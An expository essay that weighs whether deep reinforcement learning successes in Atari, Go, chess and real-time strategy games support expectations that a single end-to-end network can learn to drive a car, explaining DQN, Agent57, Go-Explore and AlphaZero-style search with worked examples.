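# Deep reinforcement learning in games as evidence for end-to-end learning on long tasks such as driving

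## The argument from games to driving

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trial and error, trying to collect as much reward as possible. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers combined it with deep neural networks to build programs that matched or beat strong human players, first at Atari video games, then at Go and chess, and finally at the online strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2. Research on self-driving cars over the same period mostly used other methods. In *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia took the game results as grounds to expect that one neural network would soon be able to drive a car. The survey was published in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2022.

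The hope that games lead to real-world problems is older than the survey. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Berner, Brockman and colleagues, who built OpenAI's Dota 2 program, describe games as stepping stones, from backgammon in 1992 through chess in 1997 to Atari in 2013. They think complex video games begin to capture the complexity and continuous nature of the real world, which chess and Go do not.

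### What reinforcement learning does

An agent (the program that acts) and an environment (whatever it acts on) take turns. The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the agent. In chess the two are practically the same, since both players see the whole board. In driving they differ, because a child behind a parked van is part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera image. The agent responds to each observation with an action, which may be a choice from a fixed list, such as a point on a Go board, or a value on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle. The environment then changes, partly because of the action and partly on its own, and sends back a reward, which is a single number.

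A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the game systems, the policy is wholly or mainly a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that its actions earn more reward. People choose what earns reward, which is easy in a board game, where they can give a point for a win and nothing for anything else. For driving, Tampuu and colleagues found that researchers most often rewarded speed along the road or towards the goal, and that several also subtracted a large amount for a crash or for straying onto the pavement.

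What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards to come. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, gives the most common form, the discounted return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, usually just below 1, so a reward counts for less the further in the future it is. The intuitive reason for discounting is that cash now is better than cash later. The mathematical reason is that the sum over an endless future may otherwise be infinite.

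Suppose a car comes up behind a van that half blocks the lane, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and only three steps matter. Pushing past the van earns 2 points for progress in each of the first two steps, then loses 10 when the car clips oncoming traffic. Braking earns 0, then 1, then 2 once the road is clear.

- Pushing past: 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × (−10) = −4.3
- Braking: 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52

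Braking is the better choice, but with an unreasonably low discount factor of γ = 0.3, pushing past scores higher, at 2 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 1.7 against 0 + 0.3 + 0.18 = 0.48 for braking. The crash is two steps away, so its penalty is discounted too heavily to change the result.

Neither a real driver nor a program knows the later rewards in advance. The program can instead use a value function, a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a given situation if the agent keeps following its policy. The value of a situation is the reward expected there plus γ times the value of the next situation. In the example, after one step of braking the remaining rewards are 1 and 2, worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The value at the start is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 2.52, as before. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on this relation. If the estimate for the next situation is good, the agent only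 needs to compare situations one step away, because a single number already sums up everything after that.

A program that learns by trial and error needs something to practise on. In games with an opponent, it usually practises by self-play, against a copy of itself that gets stronger at the same rate. The other cars in a driving simulator can be copies too, as in the experiments in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026). Two of these researchers also wrote the 2020 survey.

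Imitation learning does not use rewards. Engineers record what a human driver's car sensed and what the driver did, then train a network to reproduce the driver's actions. In 2020 this was the dominant method in end-to-end driving because recordings are easy to collect. Its known weakness is that the network learns only from situations the human got into. If the human always kept near the middle of the lane, the network has no example of how to return there after drifting to the side, and its own small errors will sooner or later make it drift. A reinforcement learning agent can learn from the consequences of its own mistakes during training, but it needs far more experience and must be allowed to make those mistakes, which is expensive or dangerous on a real road.

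### Modular and end-to-end driving

Most of the industry instead built modular systems, which divide driving into separate programs that pass their results along a chain. One set finds the lanes, cars and pedestrians in the sensor data, another locates the car on a map, another plans a path, and the last turns the path into steering and braking. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles organised by the US defence research agency DARPA, ran about thirty such modules in six layers. Separate teams can improve separate modules, and after a failure an engineer can check the intermediate results to find the module at fault.

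In a modular system, engineers must decide beforehand what each module passes on. The perception module commonly reduces every moving object to a three-dimensional box, and the planner never receives whatever the box leaves out. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball that rolls into the road. In a residential street the car should slow down because a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway braking hard for it may cause a rear-end collision. A modular car handles both cases correctly only if the perception engineers thought to detect balls and the control engineers gave the ball a different penalty in each setting. Driving involves many such cases, most of them rare.

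End-to-end driving treats everything from sensor input to driving command as one learning task. Nobody specifies what the network should extract from the images, so it can use cues that a list of bounding boxes would not contain, such as the reflection of headlights from a car hidden in darkness. The survey *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023) names simplicity as the most apparent merit, since one model handles perception, prediction and planning. But when the network fails, engineers have few intermediate results to inspect.

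The idea of learning to drive end to end goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that Dean Pomerleau described in 1989, which learned to steer a vehicle along public roads by predicting the angle of the steering wheel. Thirty years later, the direct evidence was still modest. Tampuu and colleagues collected results from NoCrash, a test in the driving simulator CARLA that requires a network to finish routes without a collision. In a town and weather absent from the training data, the best of four systems succeeded in 85% of trials in dense traffic, and the weakest in 2%. In a 2017 comparison in the same simulator, a network trained by reinforcement learning, the method behind the game results, did worse than both a modular system and a network that had imitated 14 hours of driving, even though it had practised for the equivalent of 12 days. The driving results alone would not have justified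 much confidence, so the case for end-to-end driving depended partly on the argument from games.

### The games and the 2020 argument

The games differ a good deal. Atari games are simple video games for a late-1970s home console, in which the player moves a figure or a paddle around the screen to score points. In chess, two players take turns moving pieces on a board of 64 squares until one traps the other's king. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other.

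StarCraft II and Dota 2 are played in real time. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and directs an army against an opponent who is doing the same, mostly out of sight. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete to destroy a particular building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero and gathers gold to make it stronger. A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

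Section II of the survey by Tampuu and colleagues compares modular and end-to-end driving. They first describe the success of neural networks in image recognition, translation and text generation, then credit end-to-end approaches with superhuman play at Atari and "grandmaster level results" in StarCraft and Dota 2. For the board games, they claim only that end-to-end networks were "the crucial component", which leaves room for other components. They argue that many of these tasks are "of similar complexity to driving a car" in the number of possible states and the long-term planning they need. They add that people manage to drive even when tired or distracted, and conclude that it is reasonable to expect an end-to-end approach to control a vehicle autonomously in the near future.

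Set out as premises, the part of the argument that rests on games runs as follows.

1. End-to-end neural networks have mastered these games.
2. The games have vast numbers of possible states and require long-term planning.
3. Driving is similar to the games in both respects.
4. Tasks that are alike in these two respects are also alike in whether end-to-end learning can master them.

Tampuu and colleagues state the first three premises in roughly these words. They do not state premise 4, but the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about cars. An argument from analogy is only as good as the link between the features two things share and the feature one wants to infer. Here the shared features are size and length of planning, and it is not obvious that these determine whether learning will work. A lock with 170 dials of ten digits each has 10^170 settings, about as many as Go has positions,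 and no learning method will open it by trial and error because every wrong setting gives the same feedback.

For premise 3, the survey doesn't estimate how many states driving has or how far ahead a driver must plan, so a reader cannot check the similarity from the text. The word "many" is also imprecise, because it grammatically covers the whole list of solved tasks, including translation and image recognition, while long-term planning is a reasonable description only of the games.

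The conclusion is vague about both timing and what counts as autonomous driving, and the premises clarify neither. The four premises include no dates, so even if all are true, they support the claim that an end-to-end network can learn to drive, but not that it will do so in the "near future". Tampuu and colleagues also don't define autonomous control of a vehicle. Both following an empty country lane and driving a taxi through a city at night with nobody at the wheel would meet their description.

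### Hu's version

Two years later, *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (Hu, 2022), a doctoral thesis at Cambridge, made a similar case and supplied numbers for premise 2. Hu worked with Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving, and Wayve deployed the work on its test vehicle. The thesis introduces end-to-end driving by listing recent successes of deep learning, starting with Go. Go has 2 × 10^170 legal positions, against an estimated 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, and Hu recalls that researchers therefore thought a victory over the world champion was still decades away. This example is perhaps the closest thing in either text to a reason to expect neural networks to drive soon, because a neural network succeeded at a task well before experts expected.

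The thesis uses StarCraft II and Dota 2 as its examples of long games. Hu puts the average game at 40 moves for chess and 150 for Go, while the two video games take tens of thousands of actions, and the benefit of an action may come only much later. Berner and colleagues give about 20,000 steps for a game of Dota 2, because the game runs at 30 frames a second for some 45 minutes and their program acted on every fourth frame. (They put chess at 80 moves, presumably because they count each player's move separately.) Hu also notes that players of these games see only part of the map, must act in real time, and face opponents who can counter any fixed strategy, difficulties that the survey's passage leaves out.

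Driving shares at least the first two of those difficulties, so Hu's account offers more points of resemblance than the survey's. However, Hu never says outright that driving is as complex as the games. Hu leaves premises 3 and 4 implicit and presents the games as inspiration for work on cars. The list of successes ends with the language model GPT-3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, neither of which has much to do with planning. In all the examples, a large neural network learned its task from data or experience where people had expected to need hand-written rules or much more time.

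The second half of Hu's case is an objection to modular systems, in which people write the rules for a car's decisions by hand. This approach assumes that somebody can list the situations a driver will meet, and Hu doubts that anybody can. Errors in early modules also pass to later ones, which cannot correct them. This objection does not depend on the results in Go or Dota 2.

Wayve had already tried reinforcement learning, the method behind the game systems, on a real car. In 2019 it trained a network to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of quiet country road, with a reward equal to the distance the car covered before the safety driver stepped in. The network started with random settings and learned the task after about a dozen rounds of adjustment. A year later, for city streets, Wayve turned to imitation learning and trained a network to copy expert human drivers. Hu's thesis also trains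 its driving policy on expert demonstrations. Wayve's city driving therefore took the idea of a single learned network from the games, but not the trial and error that had trained the game systems.

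## What "end-to-end" means, and how far the Atari systems show it

People use "end-to-end" loosely enough to cover both Wayve's imitation-trained networks and the game programs. In the introduction to their survey, Tampuu and colleagues call driving end-to-end whenever a neural network makes the main driving decisions, whatever its inputs and outputs and however many stages its training takes. ChauffeurNet, which they discuss, qualifies even though it receives a top-down drawing of the scene instead of camera images, so another program has to find the other cars first. It outputs a series of points for the car to pass through, which another program turns into steering. But when Tampuu and colleagues cite the games, they use "end-to-end" in the narrower sense of a single learning task.

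Under the loose definition, nearly any strong game program built around a neural network is end-to-end, so premise 1, that end-to-end networks have mastered these games, is almost trivially true. Four stricter tests distinguish the systems better.

- Raw input: the network receives what the sensors deliver, such as pixels, and not a list of objects that another program has prepared.
- One learned mapping: a single network leads from that input to the action itself.
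- No search: the system acts directly on the network's output, without working through possible future moves before each decision.
- No hand-written parts: people supply no rules or features between input and action.

None of these tests concerns where the training data came from. "Learned from scratch" means that training used no human play, and a system can be end-to-end without having learned from scratch. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, trained a network on raw pixels but started its practice from positions that human players had reached. A system can also learn from scratch without being end-to-end. Some early Atari-playing systems evolved without any human games but used a hand-written program to locate the objects on the screen.

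"Model-free" is a separate property, meaning that the system learns to act without learning to predict what the environment will do next. A model-based system learns such a predictor, often called a world model. In the approach behind *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026), the agent plays the real game only to build the world model and learns by trial and error inside that model. An agent trained this way can still act straight from a network's output, and so pass the search test. MuZero, a DeepMind program, fails the test because it searches with its learned model before each move.

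### How the Deep Q-Network works

The first system to do well on all four tests was the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. DeepMind, a London AI company, introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) and published an improved version in *Nature* in 2015. The result was unexpected because games researchers had thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, as Plaat (2026) recalls in the textbook *Learning to Play*. A backgammon program had taught itself to play at a superhuman level in the 1990s, but similar attempts at chess and Go did worse. Many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice force a program to try different positions.

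DQN plays on an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari console. The emulator produces 60 frames a second, each 210 by 160 pixels. DQN turns each frame grey, shrinks it, and crops it to a square of 84 by 84 pixels that roughly covers the playing area. Since a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, the network receives the last four frames together, a total of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Its first two layers are convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, so they can detect a pattern anywhere in it once they have learned the pattern in one place. A further layer combines the results, and the last layer has one output for each joystick action the game allows, 4 to 18 depending on the game.

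Each output is a Q-value, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards. DQN picks some actions at random and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. The random share falls from 100% to 10% over the first million frames of training.

To improve the estimates, DQN compares each one with a target:

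y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′. If the game has ended, y is r. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))².

Take Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the program moves the paddle left just as the ball breaks a brick worth 7 points. DQN clips rewards, which means that it counts any gain as 1 and any loss as −1, so that the same settings work in games with very different scoring. The reward is therefore 1. In the next situation the Q-values are 2.1 for left, 2.4 for staying put and 2.0 for right, and the target is

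y = 1 + 0.99 × 2.4 = 3.376

If the network's estimate for the move was 2.9, it was too low by 0.476. Correcting a tenth of that error would raise it to about 2.95. The higher estimate then becomes part of the target for the situation one step earlier. Over many updates, the value of a broken brick spreads backwards to the moment when the paddle has to meet the ball. A drawback of clipping is that a 7-point brick and a 1-point brick give the same reward.

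Three further devices make this work in practice. Q-learning with a neural network was known to be unstable, partly because consecutive frames are nearly identical and partly because the program's moves determine what it trains on. If moving left currently looks best, most new training data will come from the left of the screen, and any error in that estimate can reinforce itself. DQN therefore keeps its last million experiences in a replay memory and trains on small random samples from it, which also lets it use each experience more than once. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on the 2015 version, reports that performance deteriorated severely without the replay memory.

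The other source of instability is that the target contains the network's own estimate, so every update changes the target. The 2015 version calculates the target with a frozen copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshes it only every 10,000 updates.

The last device, frame skipping, saves computing time. DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between, so it can play roughly four times as many games in the same computing time. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible on every fourth frame, so the researchers had to use every third frame instead.

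### What DQN achieved

The 2013 version played seven games with the same network design and settings. The human figures in the table come from an expert with about two hours of play at each game. The last column is the human-normalised score, the usual measure in this field, which puts random play at 0% and the human at 100%:

100 × (program − random) / (human − random)

| Game | Random play | DQN | Human expert | Normalised score |
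|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro (a car race) | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

Mnih and colleagues say the bottom three games are harder because they require a strategy that extends over long time scales. So even in the first paper, the results were weak in the games where the planning required most resembles the long planning in premise 2.

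In 2015 DQN practiced 49 games for 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of continuous play per game. It did better than the best earlier learning methods on 43 games, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. The design and settings were again the same for every game, but each game had its own network, which started from random weights.

DQN passes three of the tests outright: it receives pixels, one network maps these to joystick actions, and it does no search. It nearly passes the test on hand-written parts, since people chose the cropping, frame skipping and clipping, but these are few and hardly vary between games. Earlier Atari programs relied much more on hand-written parts, such as removing the background and giving each of the console's 128 colours its own input channel, which helps because many games draw each kind of object in one colour. DQN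 also learned from scratch and without a model. The emulator supplied the reward by reading out the game score, but DQN needs the reward only during training.

### Why Montezuma's Revenge defeated it

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player guides a figure through a pyramid full of traps. DQN scored 0, the same as random play. The first points come from a key in the first of 24 rooms. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the figure has to climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to reach it. The reward is 0 at every step until the figure gets the key.

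Such a reward is called sparse, and DQN fails to learn from it because of its update rule. If all rewards so far are 0 and the network's estimates are near 0, the target is about 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0 whatever the program does. The updates therefore don't favor the actions that lead to the key, and the program can reach it only by luck.

Random play is very unlikely to reach the key. If reaching it took just ten decisions, each with one right choice among the joystick's 18 actions, random play would succeed about once in 18^10, or 3.6 trillion, attempts. DQN made only about 50 million decisions in its whole training. In the real game, several routes lead to the key, so a random choice is more likely to be right at each step, but reaching the key takes far more than ten decisions.

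When rewards are sparse, the difficulty is finding any reward at all. The game Skiing shows a different difficulty, credit assignment. The player skis downhill through gates, each missed gate adds five seconds, and the program learns the result only at the end. It always gets a reward, but it can't tell from that one number which of several hundred earlier decisions was the mistake.

### Agent57 and Go-Explore

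DeepMind's answer to both difficulties was Agent57, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built on an earlier agent of theirs called Never Give Up. The agent earns a second reward, on top of the score, for reaching unfamiliar situations. Part of this novelty reward depends on how much the present screen differs from earlier ones in the same game. The other part shrinks over the whole of training as a kind of screen becomes common. The agent learns to maximise

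score reward + β × novelty reward

for 32 different pairs of β and the discount factor γ. At one end are policies that mostly explore and discount the future steeply. At the other are policies that care only about the score, with γ as high as 0.9999, so that a reward thousands of steps away still counts.

Never Give Up divided its practice evenly among a family of policies, each with its own exploration weight and discount factor γ. Agent57 adds a controller that picks a policy before each game, favouring those that have recently scored well. In Skiing the controller soon settled on the highest γ, while in several other games it chose exploratory policies first and score-seeking ones later. Using a fixed γ of 0.9999 for all games made an older agent very unstable.

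Agent57 also estimates the two rewards with separate networks. The researchers tested this design in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares, where touching a coin earns 1 point and ends the game. The agent maximises its score by walking straight to the coin, but maximises novelty by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. When the novelty reward was large, a single network struggled to learn both behaviours, while two networks learned them.

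Agent57 was the first program to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It passed 51 within 5 billion frames per game, or about two and a half years of continuous play. Skiing took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), also from DeepMind, cut the frames needed to pass all 57 to about 390 million per game, which is still about 75 days of play.

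The benchmark itself is modest. In Montezuma's Revenge it stands at 4,753 points, and Agent57 averaged 9,352. The human world record is 1.2 million.

Go-Explore, developed at Uber at about the same time, works on exploration in another way. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that earlier methods fail for two reasons. They lose track of promising places they have already reached, and when they try to go back, the random actions meant for exploring throw them off course on the way. Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of places and treats returning and exploring as separate steps:

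1. Pick a place from the archive, preferring those it has visited less.
2. Return to it exactly, by restoring a saved state of the emulator.
3. Take 100 random actions from there.
4. Add any new place to the archive, together with the actions that led to it. If a place is already there, keep whichever route scored better.

A "place" here is a group of similar-looking screens, which the program forms by shrinking each frame to a coarse picture. The recorded routes only work if the game unfolds in exactly the same way each time. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to match or beat the recordings while the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the network chose. The network first practises from near the end of a recording, then from earlier and earlier points.

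In Montezuma's Revenge, the resulting networks averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under the same conditions. Exploration took 2 billion frames and network training took 10 billion, about six years of play in all. When the researchers defined places by room number, position, level and keys, which small hand-written programs read from the screen, the average rose to 1.73 million, above the human record.

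Go-Explore scored far higher than Agent57 under harder conditions, since DeepMind tested Agent57 without the random repeats, but its scores are weaker evidence for end-to-end learning. The final network turns pixels into actions without search, but it learned from routes that a separate, hand-designed procedure had found, and the best scores also depended on hand-written descriptions of the game. The emulator could also jump back to any saved moment, which is impossible on a real road. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided these jumps in a variant that trains a network to return to a chosen place by playing. It averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge, again with the hand-written descriptions.

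### Two hours of practice, and a real joystick

After Atari systems reached human-level scores, much of the work turned to reducing the practice they need. The usual test, Atari 100K, allows 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play, on 26 games. Its designers left out games that need advanced exploration or memory, and Montezuma's Revenge is not one of the 26.

Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, came close to average human performance within this limit. They started from BBF, a 2023 descendant of DQN with a much larger network that trains several times on each experience. Their version runs five such networks side by side and averages their Q-values. Averaging helps because the learning target uses the highest of several uncertain estimates, which tends to be too high, and averaging makes each estimate less uncertain.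 The five networks reached a normalised score of 0.96, where 1 is the human average, against 0.84 for a single network. These scores average only the middle half of all runs, because a few easy games such as Breakout would inflate a plain average. Making one network about five times as large lowered the score to 0.72. The method is model-free and passes the same tests as DQN with about a 500th of the practice, but it needs about eight times as much computation as BBF.

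Other work uses one model for all the games. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalised score of 110.4% on Atari 100K with a single model, against 114.2% for STORM, an earlier method that trains a separate model for each game. Both scores are plain averages, so they can't be compared with the 0.96 above. The small gap suggests that DQN used separate networks more for convenience than out of necessity.

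All these results come from an emulator that pauses until the program chooses an action, whereas traffic keeps moving while a driving system decides. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Atari*, removed the pause by building a robot that moves a real joystick while a camera films a small screen. The equipment adds a delay of about 165 milliseconds between an image appearing and the joystick moving, similar to human reaction time, and the game continues during that delay. The system learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in five and a half hours each, and ran for 145 hours in total without human intervention.

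This is the Atari experiment closest to driving. When the researchers moved a trained policy to a second robot, built to the same design, it played worse in all six games. In Pong the paddle went the right way and then narrowly missed the ball. The researchers tested two games further, and in both the policy improved when it kept learning on the new robot. If tiny differences between two copies of one joystick robot hurt performance this much, we should expect a larger drop when a policy moves from a simulator to a car, at least until it has practised in the car.

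The setup is also a little less end-to-end than DQN. The program uses markers on the screen to locate the picture and read the reward it has just earned, and the researchers set the joystick's 18 positions by hand.

### How much long planning Atari involves

Among the famous game results, Atari is the clearest case of a network that learns the whole way from pixels to actions. For these games, premise 1 holds even in the strict sense. The evidence for long-term planning is much weaker, because most of the games need little of it. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues, 2017) describes most arcade games as tests of fast reactions and precise timing, and names Montezuma's Revenge as one of the few that need long-term planning and a memory of things no longer on the screen. In Breakout or Pong, a good move earns points within seconds, so a program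 can score far above a human without looking far ahead.

Agents can still learn the few games with distant rewards, but they need much more practice. Agent57 needed more than 15 times as much practice to pass the human benchmark in Skiing as it needed to pass it in the first 51 games, even though a run of Skiing is short. Scores in the game are times in hundredths of a second, and the human benchmark corresponds to about 43 seconds, including penalties. A driving agent rewarded for speed along the road would receive a reward at every step, much as points come steadily in Breakout, so it would not face the long stretch without reward that stopped DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. Its problem would be more like Skiing whenever an early choice, such as taking the wrong lane before a junction, reduced its reward only much later.

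## Planning: search and learned judgement in Go and chess

A strong Go or chess player has to look many moves ahead, so these two games provide evidence about planning that most Atari games don't. A program can plan explicitly, by searching through possible continuations before each move and comparing the positions they lead to. It can also plan in a looser sense, by choosing a move in a single pass through a neural network whose calculations already take future moves into account.

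Planning in the looser sense is hard to detect from outside, because a network can also play well by recognising which kind of move usually suits a position. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

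Explicit search is the older approach. Plaat traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, which paired a search function with an evaluation function that scores the positions the search reaches. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still had this design. The design suits chess much better than Go. A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves, so the next four moves can be played in about 30⁴ = 810,000 ways, compared with about 17 billion at the start of a Go game. Go programs improved greatly after 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of trying them all. The programs then stayed at strong amateur level for years.

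### How AlphaZero searches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's network takes a board position and produces a policy output, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value output, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

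The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. It grows the tree by running simulations, 800 per move during training, each with four steps.

1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each position in the tree until reaching a position that the tree doesn't yet contain.
2. Expansion: add that position to the tree, with its legal moves.
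3. Evaluation: run the network once on the new position to get its move probabilities and its value.
4. Backup: go back along the path and include the new value in the running average of every move on it. The sign flips at each step, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The score in the selection step comes from a formula known as PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

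Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have tried move a. P(a) is the probability the network gave the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of times the search has tried any move in this position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that the network gave a high probability and the search has rarely tried.

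Suppose a position has three legal moves, c is 1.5, and the search has run 100 simulations from that position, so √N is 10.

| Move | P | Times tried | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The next simulation tries move C, although it looks worst so far, because five attempts are too few to rule it out. If the new position at the end of that path has a value of −0.5 for the player choosing here, C's average falls to −0.25 and its score to 0.18. The simulation after that tries B. The search thus spends most of its simulations on good moves but still tries the others occasionally. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, describes the policy as controlling the breadth of the tree and the value as controlling its depth, since the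 program can stop at any position and use the network's estimate instead of playing the game to its end.

After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often. During training, it instead picks moves at random in proportion to the number of tries, so that its games vary. Training pushes the network's move probabilities towards each move's share of the simulations, and its value output towards the final result of the game. If 500 of the 800 simulations went to A, 200 to B and 100 to C, the probabilities move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 towards 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The network gradually learns to give immediately the answer that took 800 simulations to find, and the next search starts from a better network.

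### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, the first program in this line, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. It relied on people in several ways. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it by self-play. A separate value network learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. The networks received the stones on the board along with features that people had designed, such as whether a particular capturing sequence would work. During the search, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out to the end.

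In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using human games. It started from random play and trained on 4.9 million games against itself over three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. Google DeepMind (2017) reported that it then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

AlphaZero removed the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had relied on a Go position being equivalent when rotated or reflected, which isn't true of chess, where pawns move in only one direction. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, with almost the same settings, on 44 million self-play games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against the shogi champion program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version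 of AlphaGo Zero. Training took between 9 and 34 hours, but DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games.

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. A good network can therefore replace much of the search, but evidently not all of it, since AlphaZero still had a minute per move, enough time to examine several million positions.

All three programs had the exact rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019, published in *Nature* in 2020) introduced DeepMind's MuZero, which searches without being given them. One part of its network turns the observation, such as a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third part produces a policy and a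 value, as in AlphaZero. The search can then run entirely on hidden states. Training only requires the hidden states to give correct rewards, policies and values, so MuZero doesn't learn to predict what the next screen will look like.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi and set a new record on Atari. Search mattered far more in the board games than on Atari, where most games need little planning. MuZero still played well on Atari when it skipped the search and followed its policy.

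### How strong the networks are without search

AlphaGo Zero's ratings with and without search show how much the search contributes. On the Elo scale, used in both chess and Go, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as that opponent. DeepMind's *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero gives the full program a rating of 5,185 and its network alone, playing whichever move it considers most probable, 3,055. At that gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Still, 3,055 is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, so the network plays at roughly professional level with a single pass per move.

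Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues made the same comparison for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. In the column for the value network alone, the program tries each legal move once and picks the one that leads to the position the network rates best.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search (400 simulations) |
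|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search adds between 440 and 693 points, even with half the simulations AlphaZero used in training. Ruoss and colleagues caution that the programs in their tournament differ in too many ways for exact comparison, but each row compares the same network with and without search.

For the strongest Go and chess programs, then, premise 1 is false in the strict sense. They use search, which the test rules out, and all of them except MuZero also use hand-written rules inside the search. Tampuu and colleagues are right to call networks only the "crucial component" here, since search without deep networks had left Go programs at amateur level, and the networks without search are far weaker than the full programs. Go and chess are therefore weaker examples of end-to-end success than Atari.

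The best reply is that a car doesn't need to plan as well as Stockfish. If a network without search can play chess as well as a very good human, that might be enough for driving. To test how well such a network could play, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move and picks the best.

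This program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain much of this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The program also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with search and 56.1% for AlphaZero's policy network alone.

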